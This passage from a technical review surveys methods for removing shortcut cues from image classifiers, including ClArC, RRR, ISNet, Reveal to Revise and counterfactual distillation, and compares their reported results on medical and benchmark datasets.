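Projective ClArC nearly closed the accuracy gap between images with and without the logo, but only because the network now failed on both. Rectification with 20 images closed the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. On skin lesions, where coloured patches appeared only on benign cases, accuracy was 87.5% with patches and 61.5% without. Editing the network with ten cleaned images changed these to 62.5% and 61.0%.

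Choosing the layer by attribution made little difference on CIFAR-10 but a larger one on skin lesions. With one cleaned image on CIFAR-10, always editing the final layer left a gap of 2.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the chosen layer. On skin lesions, the gaps were 4.5 and 1.5 points.

The method's main limitation is that it needs a cleaned copy of the image. Yang and colleagues covered the coloured patches by hand with skin from elsewhere in the photograph, which works for a patch or a logo but not for a cue such as gender. The argument that an edit will leave other predictions intact assumes that the network saw the cue during training and that C includes activations from images with the cue. Someone who has only the finished model and a few photographs may not be able to meet that condition.

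## Retraining a model so that it stops using a shortcut

Someone who still has the training data can train the network again instead of editing its weights by hand. Retraining from scratch is more thorough, but fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights, takes much less compute. Either way, training has to make the shortcut useless or penalize its use, by changing the images, the activations or the loss (the number that training minimizes).

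### Editing the training images

The simplest way to edit the training data is to delete every image that contains the cue. Anders and colleagues point out that this also discards the valid features in those images, which hurts most when data are scarce. If most images contain the cue, one can instead delete the images without it, since a feature that every image shares cannot help the model tell classes apart.

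Fine-tuning a model after deleting the images that contain a shortcut can leave the shortcut in place. In the invented horse classifier, the tag has a weight of 5. Each training step changes this weight in proportion to the tag's value in the image, so if no image contains a tag, the weight stays at 5. This may be why ordinary fine-tuning on clean images hardly helped in the pruning experiments of Linhardt and colleagues. Training from scratch is safer after deleting images.

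Cropping removes a cue and keeps the rest of the image, but it works only if the cue is near the edge. An opaque watermark across the middle can't simply be removed, because the pixels underneath are lost. It is easier to paste the watermark onto other images. Suppose a dataset has 100 images of horses, 20 of them with a tag, and 900 other images without one, so every tagged image shows a horse. After someone pastes the tag onto 180 of the other images, only 20 of the 200 tagged images show horses. This is 10%, the same as the share of horses in the whole dataset, so the tag no longer predicts whether an image shows a horse. The method requires a cue that someone can copy convincingly, such as a tag or a colour, and gender would be much harder to copy.

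Anders and colleagues retrained the networks that had learned to associate a colour with one handwritten digit. Before retraining, some of these networks were only about 10% accurate when every test digit had that colour. After further training with a fifth of the images in every class coloured, all the networks' accuracy on the coloured test digits came close to the 99% they reached on ordinary test data.

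On 100 ImageNet classes, fine-tuning on edited images brought accuracy on images with the jigsaw pattern back up to about 50%. It also made the Chinese watermark from the carton class much less harmful, but made little difference for the garbage truck watermark, which had barely affected the network before.

### Adding the cue to the activations

Augmentative ClArC makes the same kind of edit inside the network, so it also works for cues that can't be pasted into an image. It uses the same formula as Projective ClArC, except that z is the mean activation of images with the cue instead of clean images. Suppose the CAV is again v = (0.6, 0.8) and images with a tag have an average component of 3 along v. A clean image at (1, 0.5) has a component of 1, so the method adds two units of v and moves it to (2.2, 2.1). The later layers then receive activations that resemble those of an image with a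 tag.

Delzer and Bender explain that augmentative ClArC needs fine-tuning because it makes every image look tagged, and the original network would classify them all as horses. During fine-tuning, the tag component no longer distinguishes the classes, so the later layers have to use something else. Projective ClArC often needs no fine-tuning because it makes every image look clean, and the network already classifies clean images sensibly.

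The weights of the layers up to the correction must stay frozen during retraining because the CAV describes how those layers represent the tag. If the weights changed, the tag could move to a different direction, and the method would keep adding a vector that no longer represented it.

In their ImageNet experiments, Anders and colleagues applied the change to activations with 50% probability and mixed the original and altered activations equally. The corrected network was as accurate on ordinary images as a network with standard fine-tuning. It did far better than that network when they added the cue to all validation activations, for all four cues they examined closely. The correction worked best at the input layer for the jigsaw pattern and at a deep layer for the mannequin heads in the class "stole".

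However, the test used the same CAV as the training to add the cue to the activations. It therefore shows only that the network ignores that vector, which may not match the real cue. LRP heatmaps suggested that the vector matched the cue for the jigsaw pattern, the grey border and the mannequin heads. For the coloured pattern on ocarinas, relevance remained on parts of the pattern, so the CAV had probably captured it poorly.

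### Penalizing the gradient

Adding a cue to the training data discourages its use only indirectly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a direct penalty in 2017, called Right for the Right Reasons (RRR). In simplified form,

loss = classification loss + λ × Σ_i (M_i × g_i)²,

where g_i is the gradient at pixel i, M_i is 1 for pixels the network should ignore and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the horse classifier, the gradient for the tag is 5, which gives a penalty of 25λ. Lowering the tag's weight to 1 would reduce this to λ.

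A network can reduce this penalty by making all its gradients smaller, without relying more on the object. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) used a variant based on the cosine similarity between the mask and the absolute gradients. They chose it for stability, but it also prevents this problem, because shrinking every gradient by the same factor leaves the similarity unchanged.

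RRR needs a mask for each image that contains the cue. If the cue is a change in brightness, the mask covers the entire image, including the valid evidence. Right Reason ClArC avoids masks by penalizing the gradient along a CAV. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, define the penalty as

L_RR = (∇_a [m · f(a)] · v)²,

where a contains the activations at the chosen layer, f(a) contains the class scores and m contains one weight per class. The gradient in this formula measures how the weighted sum of scores responds to a small change in the activations, and its product with v measures the response to a little more of the cue. Training adds λ × L_RR to the classification loss and keeps the layers up to the CAV frozen, for the same reason as before.

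Setting the class weights m to 1 for "horse" and 0 for every other class trains the network to ignore the tag only when it computes the horse score. To correct all classes, Dreyer and colleagues choose each weight at random from 1 and −1 for every image. If every weight were 1, effects on different classes could cancel. For example, if a little more of the cue raised one score by 3 and lowered another by 3, the sum would not change and the penalty would be zero. With random weights, equal signs give a penalty of 0 and opposite signs give 6² = 36, so the average is 18, or 3² + 3². In general, the average penalty is the sum of the squared effects on the individual classes, so the effects cannot cancel.

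The experiments used four cues. Three were added artificially, each to images of one class: increased brightness in hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, a message hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values in skin lesion photographs, and a timestamp in photographs of tench, a fish. The fourth occurred naturally in photographs of celebrities, where people with visible collars rarely had blond hair. The table shows the accuracy of VGG-16 on images with the cue after ten passes through the training data.

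| Method | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.8% | 34.9% | 43.5% | 82.8% |
| RRR | 49.8% | 42.8% | 49.6% | 91.2% |
| Projective ClArC | 77.4% | 49.0% | 62.6% | 60.8% |
| Augmentative ClArC | 69.0% | 49.5% | 60.9% | 90.4% |
| Right Reason ClArC | 77.7% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 92.6% |

Right Reason ClArC had the best or joint-best result in all twelve combinations of cue and network, but some of its leads were smaller than the uncertainty. On ResNet-18, for example, it reached 75.3% on the collar images and RRR reached 74.7%, with standard errors of 2.8 points. Right Reason ClArC lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1.9 points for VGG-16, but by 5.5 points for EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions.

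Class weights are useful when correcting for the timestamp because a network may reasonably use digits to recognise other classes, such as a digital clock or a scoreboard. On VGG-16, Augmentative and Projective ClArC lowered accuracy on the classes whose outputs responded most strongly to a timestamp. Right Reason ClArC, applied only to "tench", left accuracy on those classes intact.

Training VGG-16 took about 20% longer with Right Reason ClArC and 73% longer with RRR, which needs gradients back to the pixels. The main weakness of Right Reason ClArC is that it depends on the CAV. Pahde and colleagues stress that an inaccurate CAV makes the penalty suppress the wrong thing, and in these experiments the covariance CAV gave clearly better corrections than CAVs from classifier weights.

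### Making LRP part of the loss

ISNet penalizes LRP relevance itself. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, describe the original network and three faster versions. The loss is

loss = (1 − P) × classification loss + P × heatmap loss,

where the heatmap loss grows with the relevance on the background and P, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Each training image needs a mask that separates the foreground from the background. People can draw these masks, or a segmentation model can produce them. The finished classifier needs neither masks nor heatmaps, so it runs as fast as an ordinary one.

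Training on a heatmap requires knowing how the heatmap changes with each weight. This can be calculated because LRP consists of multiplications, divisions and additions, which make a pixel's relevance a function of the weights. Take the neuron h1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) from the network worked by hand, with x1 = 1, x2 = 2 and w = 1. It passes its relevance of 3 down by the ε-rule with ε = 1, and the tag, x2, receives 2/(3 + 1) × 3 = 1.5. If w falls to 0.5, the neuron's activation and relevance are both 2, and the tag receives 1/(2 + 1) × 2 = 0.67. Software that computes gradients can find how fast the tag's relevance changes with each weight in the network and adjust the weights accordingly.

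Bassi and colleagues also give a short way to compute such heatmaps, LRP-Flex. Dividing the ε-rule by the activations, as in the proof that LRP-0 equals gradient times input, gives

c_i = Σ_j w_ij × a_j / (a_j + ε) × c_j.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation can be computed as the usual gradient calculation with one extra factor at each ReLU. The program changes the backward step of the ReLUs, computes the gradient and multiplies it by the input. This works for any network whose hidden layers use only ReLUs as activation functions, and the code is about a tenth as long as an earlier implementation.

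Penalizing only the heatmap of the winning class is not enough. In the two-class example, the tag had no relevance for the winning class but a relevance of 3 for the other class. The original ISNet therefore computes a heatmap for every class, which makes training time grow in proportion to the number of classes. The three faster versions avoid this in different ways:

- Dual ISNet starts from all the class scores at once and computes two heatmaps. In the ε-rule heatmap, positive relevance for one class can cancel negative relevance for another. The z⁺-rule heatmap has no negative relevance, so nothing in it can cancel.
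- Selective ISNet explains ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the lowest-scoring class. This quantity depends on every class score.
- Stochastic ISNet explains one randomly chosen class per image. It picks the winning class half the time, because otherwise a dataset with many classes would rarely show what supports the winner.

All versions train at a similar speed with three classes or fewer, but with 30 classes the new versions are 10 to 20 times as fast as the original. For a dataset of 120 dog breeds, Bassi and colleagues estimate that the original would need two months of training, while the new versions took about a day.

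The main medical test used chest X-rays of people with COVID-19, people with pneumonia and healthy people. Different classes came from different hospitals, so a model could identify the class from text and marks outside the lungs. The masks marked the lungs as foreground, and the test images came from hospitals that supplied no training data. The table shows the F1 score, averaged over the three classes.

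| Network | F1 at other hospitals |
|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.546 |
| RRR | 0.550 |
| Classifier that sees only the segmented lungs | 0.645 |
| Original ISNet | 0.773 |
| Selective ISNet | 0.770 |
| Stochastic ISNet | 0.731 |
| Dual ISNet | 0.715 |

The gain over the standard classifier is large. Erasing the background worked less well than penalizing relevance there, which Bassi and colleagues attribute to the outline of the erased area becoming a cue itself. ISNet can't help with a cue inside the lungs, such as a difference in contrast between scanners. It would also be the wrong choice for a task in which the surroundings are valid evidence.

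### Finding, locating, correcting and checking again

These methods need labels or masks that someone has to produce. Reveal to Revise combines finding a shortcut and correcting it in a four-step cycle.

1. Find a suspicious cue with SpRAy or CRP.
2. Label the images that contain it, fit a CAV and locate the cue in each image.
3. Correct the model with RRR, ClArC or a similar method.
4. Test the model again on images with and without the cue, and return to the first step if another cue turns up.

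LRP locates the cue in each image. The backward pass starts at the layer of the concept activation vector (CAV), where each neuron's relevance is its activation multiplied by its entry in the CAV. The resulting heatmap shows which pixels contribute to the model's measure of the cue, rather than to a class score. Thresholding the heatmap gives a mask, which Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) uses in the third step. In the fourth step, the analyst uses the same mask to cut out a plaster and paste it onto clean test images.

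Pahde and colleagues ran the cycle on 25,331 skin lesion photographs and 12,611 hand X-rays. On the X-rays, CRP revealed a shortcut that SpRAy had not separated. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to mark the side. The X-rays are scaled so that all the hands are a similar size, which makes the letter look larger next to a small child's hand. The network used the letter's size to estimate age.

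For the skin lesions, VGG-16 was corrected for three cues, one after another. The penalty for each cue stayed in place during later corrections so that the network would not learn that cue again.

| Corrected so far | Relevance on marker, plaster, ruler | Accuracy with marker, plaster, ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4%, 45.5%, 24.2% | 71.8%, 71.5%, 68.7% |
| Skin marker | 13.1%, 35.0%, 21.3% | 72.2%, 72.6%, 68.4% |
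| Marker and plaster | 12.8%, 16.8%, 16.8% | 72.3%, 74.6%, 68.6% |
| All three | 14.6%, 15.7%, 8.5% | 72.4%, 74.5%, 71.8% |

Accuracy on the original test set stayed at about 80%. The first correction also reduced the relevance on plasters, perhaps because the network represented the two cues with overlapping features. The improvements in accuracy are small compared with the changes in relevance. Some of the remaining gap to 80% may be unavoidable, since a pasted plaster can cover part of the lesion.

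*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* extends the cycle to four medical datasets, covering skin lesions, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. It reports successful corrections in VGG16, ResNet50 and vision transformers. Its main addition is a way to reduce labelling work. An analyst starts with a few images that contain the cue, fits a CAV and ranks the remaining images by how far their activations extend along it. A person then checks the top-ranked images, corrects their labels and refits the CAV. This method found unlabelled rulers and pacemakers in some of the highest-ranked images.

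The best layer depended on both the cue and the purpose. Late layers could detect pacemakers, but early ones could not. Middle layers located an inserted timestamp best, while earlier layers were better for a black circle resembling the edge of a microscope's view. The masks for the circle still overlapped poorly with the true area because the network responded mainly to the circle's border. A penalty limited to such a mask would leave much of the artifact uncovered. No single search method was enough. Rulers formed a cluster only in the hidden layers, and a very common cue may not stand out as unusual.

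### Clean heatmaps from a model that still uses the cue

Adding a heatmap penalty to the loss trains a network to produce heatmaps that don't highlight the cue, but the network may still use the cue. Developers can alter a model's heatmaps without changing its predictions, so Anders and colleagues conclude that loss-based corrections aren't generally guaranteed to work.

Bassi and colleagues report that GAIN, a method that penalizes Grad-CAM heatmaps, worked on the dog photographs. On the chest X-rays, however, it unintentionally trained the network to produce Grad-CAM heatmaps that hid its use of the background. The network's F1 score at other hospitals was 0.466, lower than the standard classifier's.

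They maintain that training on LRP heatmaps is immune to this problem. The best support is an experiment on dog photographs in which a number in the background identified the breed. The standard classifier's AUROC was 1 with the number present, 0.547 with it absent and 0.454 with it misleading. Dual ISNet scored 0.905 in all three conditions, which would be very unlikely if it were still using the number in some hidden way.

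A network can use a cue that never receives relevance, so "immune" is still too strong. Suppose a hidden neuron computes t = ReLU(tag − 0.5), the horse score is ReLU(shape − 10t), and "no horse" always scores 1. With a shape of 3 and no tag, the horse score is 3 and the network answers "horse". Adding a tag of strength 1 makes t = 0.5 and the horse score 0, so the answer changes. Yet the tag's relevance under the ε-rule is zero in both images, because t is inactive in the first and the horse output is inactive in the second, with no relevance to pass down. The gradient at the tag is also zero in both, so RRR would miss the cue too. Right Reason ClArC could detect it if its CAV pointed along t, because the horse score in the untagged image has a gradient of −10 with respect to t. This example doesn't show that ordinary training ever produces such a network, and the dog experiment suggests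 that it did not there.

In the Reveal to Revise experiments, the relevance on a shortcut did not match how much the model relied on it. Pahde and colleagues inserted text into some melanoma images and measured the relevance on that text. To test reliance, they measured accuracy when every test image contained the text.

| Network and correction | Relevance on text, before and after | Accuracy with text, before and after |
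|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, RRR | 37.6%, 16.9% | 35.6%, 75.7% |
| VGG-16, RRR | 76.3%, 12.0% | 19.1%, 32.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, Augmentative ClArC | 63.9%, 65.6% | 30.2%, 79.4% |

Correction removed most of VGG-16's relevance on the text, but the text still severely reduced the network's accuracy. On test images without the text, the corrected network's accuracy was 85.4%. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layers, and they think the cue was too strong to unlearn that way. In contrast, EfficientNet-B0 became much less dependent on the text, even though its relevance on the text rose slightly.

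In their timestamp experiment, Dreyer and colleagues compared two corrections of the same VGG-16 network. RRR left less relevance on the timestamp than Right Reason ClArC did (6.8% against 8.7%). But accuracy on images with the timestamp was also lower with RRR (49.6% against 62.6%), so choosing by the heatmaps would have meant picking the less effective correction.

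## Judging whether the correction worked

In the timestamp experiment, relevance and accuracy favoured different corrections. Anyone who corrects a model therefore needs several measurements, each made both before and after the correction:

- Average and worst group accuracy on new images in which the cue no longer predicts the label.
- The intervention test that confirmed the shortcut. A successful correction might lower the spurious score for a source tag from 0.9 to 0.05.
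- Accuracy on images without the cue. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* warns of "collateral damage" to valid features whose representation overlaps with the cue's. Colour patterns in a skin lesion, for example, may overlap with natural variation in skin tone.
- The share of relevance on the cue.

A small performance gap between images with and without the cue is not enough to show that the correction worked, because a network that fails on both also has a small gap. This happened with Projective ClArC in the CIFAR-10 test by Yang and colleagues.

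Low relevance on the cue is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence that a correction worked. LRP would assign no relevance to the tag in a network whose weights are all zero, though that network cannot recognise horses. The evidence is even weaker if the correction penalized relevance or gradients.

A heatmap can even look worse after a successful correction. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) corrected a hair-colour classifier that relied on gender, raising its worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 84.3%. Their example heatmaps for these portraits (class activation maps, not LRP) highlighted the hair for the original network and the face for the corrected one. They describe hair colour as the bias here, so the heatmaps may come from a second experiment, in which they swapped the label and the shortcut. The move to the face would then be an improvement, but it would be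 a failure if the task were still to classify hair colour.

### Three corrections that do not use a CAV

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections on the datasets they had used to test SpRAy. For each of the nine dataset versions, they trained one ResNet-18 from random weights and applied all five corrections to it. Each version except Follicles had 800 training images, with only 8 training images and 2 validation images in each small group. The test sets ranged from 1,600 images for Squares to 20,260 for hair colour, except for Follicles, which had only about 150.

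Two of the corrections were Projective ClArC, here with fine-tuning, and Right Reason ClArC. The other three work differently.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network has learned the valid features but gives them too little weight in its last layer. It retrains only that layer, on a set with the same number of images from every group. The smallest group limits the size of this set, so DFR usually had 4 × 8 = 32 images.

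Group DRO, by Sagawa and colleagues, changes the loss. Standard training minimizes the average loss over all images, so 392 ordinary images far outweigh 8 exceptions. Group DRO computes a separate loss for each group and gives more weight to groups whose loss has been high. It also adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n images. With C = 2, this adds 0.71 for a group of 8 and 0.10 for a group of 392. The method needs strong regularization, which limits how closely the network can fit individual images. Without it, the network can memorize the exceptions.

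*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), a four-step method that creates new training images and needs no group labels.

1. For each image, a generative model produces a counterfactual, a slightly altered version that the network assigns to the other class.
2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, decides whether the true class has changed.
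3. If it has not, the altered image joins the training data under its original label.
4. The network trains on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle can start again.

Suppose a network uses a watermark to detect smiles. To turn a serious face into a "smiling" one, the generative model makes the watermark bolder. The teacher sees that the face is still serious, so the image is added to the training data as "not smiling". Serious faces with bold watermarks are rare in the data, and the network needs more examples of them. The 2023 version also kept the counterfactuals that the teacher accepted, with their new labels. Delzer and Bender discarded these because they mostly fall into groups that are already large.

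### Results with the true group labels

The table shows average group accuracy on the test data, in per cent. Every method except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Dataset | None | CFKD | Right Reason ClArC | Projective ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
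| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Hair colour, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Hair colour, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
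| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD had the best result in six of the nine rows. On symmetric Squares, it raised worst group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3%, compared with 53.6% for Right Reason ClArC. When gender was the shortcut for hair colour, only CFKD helped much. On the symmetric version of that dataset, DFR slightly raised the average but lowered worst group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%.

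The ranking changes on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the hospital's colour cast is the shortcut. Right Reason ClArC did best on the symmetric version, and its lead over CFKD was much larger in the worst group (68.7% against 45.9%) than on average. On the asymmetric version, neither method improved average accuracy, and CFKD lowered worst group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR had the highest average accuracy there, 0.8 points above Group DRO, but Group DRO had much higher worst group accuracy (75.6% against 60.5%).

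Delzer and Bender could not explain CFKD's failure. The counterfactuals looked plausible to them, but judging altered tissue images takes expertise in pathology.

None of the corrections in this table uses LRP. ClArC needs labels to fit its CAV, and here the labels were given. LRP would be used only if the labels had to come from SpRAy.

### Results with SpRAy's labels

Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment on the five dataset versions for which SpRAy's labels were usable. Each cell gives average group accuracy with the true labels, then with SpRAy's.

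| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right Reason ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1, 52.1 | 61.3, 64.2 | 78.6, 76.1 | 79.6, 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9, 68.8 | 77.1, 76.8 | 85.2, 76.2 | 92.4, 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5, 54.0 | 56.3, 59.6 | 65.9, 64.6 | 68.7, 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8, 77.5 | 81.0, 77.0 | 81.5, 76.5 | 75.1, 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7, 76.1 | 79.2, 73.5 | 76.6, 78.3 | 79.8, 68.8 |

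Most results got worse with imperfect group labels. On Follicles, Right Reason ClArC fell below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Projective ClArC still improved on the uncorrected network in all five rows, so a pipeline that starts from LRP heatmaps can work even with imperfect labels. CFKD doesn't use group labels, so its results stayed the same, and it remained the best method on every dataset here except Camelyon17.

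SpRAy's labels were almost perfect on Squares, yet Right Reason ClArC gained 7.2 points on the symmetric version and Projective ClArC lost 9 points on the asymmetric one. Label errors can hardly explain changes of that size. Delzer and Bender attribute them mainly to the way they had to choose the final model.

### Choosing a model with two images per group

Most corrections have settings, such as the layer and the strength of the penalty. Delzer and Bender tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation data. With two validation images in a small group, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average by 12.5.

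Suppose a corrected network is still right only half the time in both small groups of a symmetric dataset. If its errors are independent, it has a 0.5⁴ chance, or about 6%, of correctly classifying all four validation images from those groups. A search over 100 such networks would find about six that look perfect on the small groups. A much better network that is right 90% of the time has a 0.9⁴ chance, or about 66%, of getting all four right, so the search could easily select one of the bad networks instead.

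In several of the experiments, validation results were a poor guide to which version of a correction would work best on test data. For hair colour with the asymmetric split, Projective ClArC worked best on test data at the sixth layer, but the first did best on the validation images. On Follicles, the chosen version of Projective ClArC scored 76.6%, while a version that differed only in using the covariance CAV would have scored 81.1%. For Right Reason ClArC on Follicles with SpRAy's labels, choosing by validation accuracy was hardly better than choosing at random.

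A method with more settings to try has more chances to fit the validation images by luck. Right Reason ClArC had the largest search of the methods that used group labels, with penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 million. DFR and Group DRO had few settings to tune, which probably made Group DRO's results steadier.

CFKD avoids group accuracy by using

feedback accuracy = counterfactuals the teacher accepts / all counterfactuals.

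A high value means the network now changes its answer mainly when the valid feature changes. But this measure depends on a good teacher. For the other methods, more validation images of exceptions would make the accuracy estimates more precise. If a group's true accuracy is 50%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 35 percentage points with 2 images and 7 points with 50.

### How much weight the ranking can bear

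CFKD's lead is good evidence that new images of rare groups help, but it is weak evidence about LRP. The result is also not independent, because Bender helped to develop CFKD, and both Delzer and Bender worked on a later version of it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues had already reported the same CFKD scores for Follicles and the four symmetric datasets in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025). But DFR's score went from 71.9% in that paper to 63.2% in the 2026 study on symmetric Camelyon17, and from 73.3% to 82.7% on Follicles. Gaps of a few points between methods therefore mean little, especially since Delzer and Bender trained only one original network per dataset version.

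The teacher also gave CFKD an advantage. Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information about the task that the other methods lacked, although those methods had perfect group labels and CFKD did not. They generated four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, so a human teacher would have to make about 4,000 judgements for most of these datasets.

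Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher on Squares, with a weaker correlation between shortcut and label. The human improved the network, though less than the model teacher did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the network's accuracy to chance, so the gain came from the judgements and not just from the extra images. However, anyone can judge the brightness of a square, while tissue samples are much harder to judge.

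CFKD also depends heavily on the method that generates the counterfactuals. With the method Delzer and Bender used, CFKD raised accuracy on symmetric Camelyon17 from 55.3% to 78.7%. Of three alternatives, one left accuracy at 55.3% and the other two lowered it to 48.4% and 50.8%.

DFR, in contrast, was at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining the last layer on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender used training images so that every method had the same data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly, which left almost nothing to learn. With the usual classification loss, the training signal for a class score is the predicted probability minus the correct one, so a probability of 0.999 for the right class gives a signal of only −0.001. DFR came second on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network classified only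 81.6% of them correctly.

Group DRO may have been affected in the same way, since it is normally used to train a network from scratch, but here it was used to correct one that was already trained.

### Comparisons with more data

DFR and Group DRO do much better on large datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 networks in Li and colleagues' comparison, which includes their own method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF).

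| Method | Waterbirds | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| NSF | 91.1% | 84.3% |

DFR raised worst-group accuracy on hair colour by 41 points, but lowered it slightly in Delzer and Bender's symmetric version. The full dataset has more than 200,000 portraits, so DFR can draw on far more than eight blond men.

NSF gets close to these results without group labels. It assumes that the shortcut is strong enough to place exceptions nearer to the centre of the wrong class in the network's last hidden layer, so a landbird on water would lie closer to the average waterbird. NSF splits each class into two parts on this basis and averages the parts with equal weight. Suppose land counts as +1 and water as −1, and 90 of 100 landbirds are on land. The ordinary class average for the background is 0.8, while the average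 of the two parts is 0. NSF then rescales the features to move images towards these balanced averages, which shrinks the background feature, and retrains the classifier. This takes seconds. On chest X-rays, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, but overall accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%.

An even simpler step that can help is to whiten the network's final features, which means rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and all vary equally. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) studied this for linear classifiers in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Training usually penalizes large weights, which favours features that vary a lot. If the background varies five times as much as the beak, it needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the score, so its squared weight is 25 times smaller. Whitening removes this advantage.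 On Waterbirds, it raised worst group accuracy by 13.5 points without any group labels, and it also improved DFR. On a text task where negation words were the shortcut, it made no significant difference to an ordinary linear classifier, perhaps because that cue is not a simple one.

Neither of these comparisons includes ClArC. Bender and colleagues did vary the amount of data for Right Reason ClArC, on the Squares and smiling datasets. Right Reason ClArC improved faster than CFKD as the number of images grew, but still performed worse. They also tried CFKD and DFR on UNI, a large pretrained model for tissue images. On symmetric Camelyon17, CFKD beat DFR by 6.8 points with the small network trained from scratch, but by only 2.3 with a fine-tuned UNI and 1.6 with a linear classifier on UNI's unchanged features. Much of CFKD's advantage may therefore be specific to small networks with little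 data.

### When one shortcut replaces another

A network that can no longer use one shortcut may turn to the next easiest cue. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 paper, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, whose subtitle states that mitigating one shortcut amplifies others.

Group accuracy can fail to reveal that a corrected network relies on another spurious feature. Suppose 95% of horse photographs and 5% of other photographs contain hurdles, whether or not they have a source tag. A corrected network that classifies by hurdles alone, ignoring the tag, is 95% accurate in all four groups defined by class and tag. Its average and worst-group accuracy are therefore both 95%, even though it uses no features of the horses themselves.

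This could have happened in Delzer and Bender's study, since they measured only one shortcut per dataset. SpRAy's clusters also revealed cues other than the intended ones. Some tissue images had a black bar that appeared only in the healthy class, and some portraits clustered by background colour. Nobody had labelled these features, so the study could not test whether the corrected networks relied on them more than before.

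The limited evidence mildly suggests that corrected networks turn to valid features rather than to other spurious cues. Bender and colleagues generated counterfactuals before and after applying CFKD. To change "not blond" to "blond", the original network's counterfactuals altered makeup, while the corrected network's altered hair colour. On Follicles, the counterfactuals altered the size of the follicle before correction and the cells inside it afterwards. In both cases the network seems to have turned to the valid feature, but these are a few selected examples. In the Reveal to Revise experiments, correcting for one cue mostly lowered the relevance on the others too, although correcting for rulers slightly raised it on skin markers.

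Grouping images by a second cue as well is rarely practical. Two classes and two cues make eight groups, and if 2% of a class of 500 images break the usual pattern for each cue independently, only 0.2 images on average break both. An intervention test does not need these rare images, because the experimenter can add each cue separately. To test directly for substitution, an experimenter could plant two cues in the training data, correct the network for one and measure the spurious score of both. If correcting for a tag lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.1 but raises the score for hurdles from 0.2 to 0.7, the network has replaced one shortcut with another.
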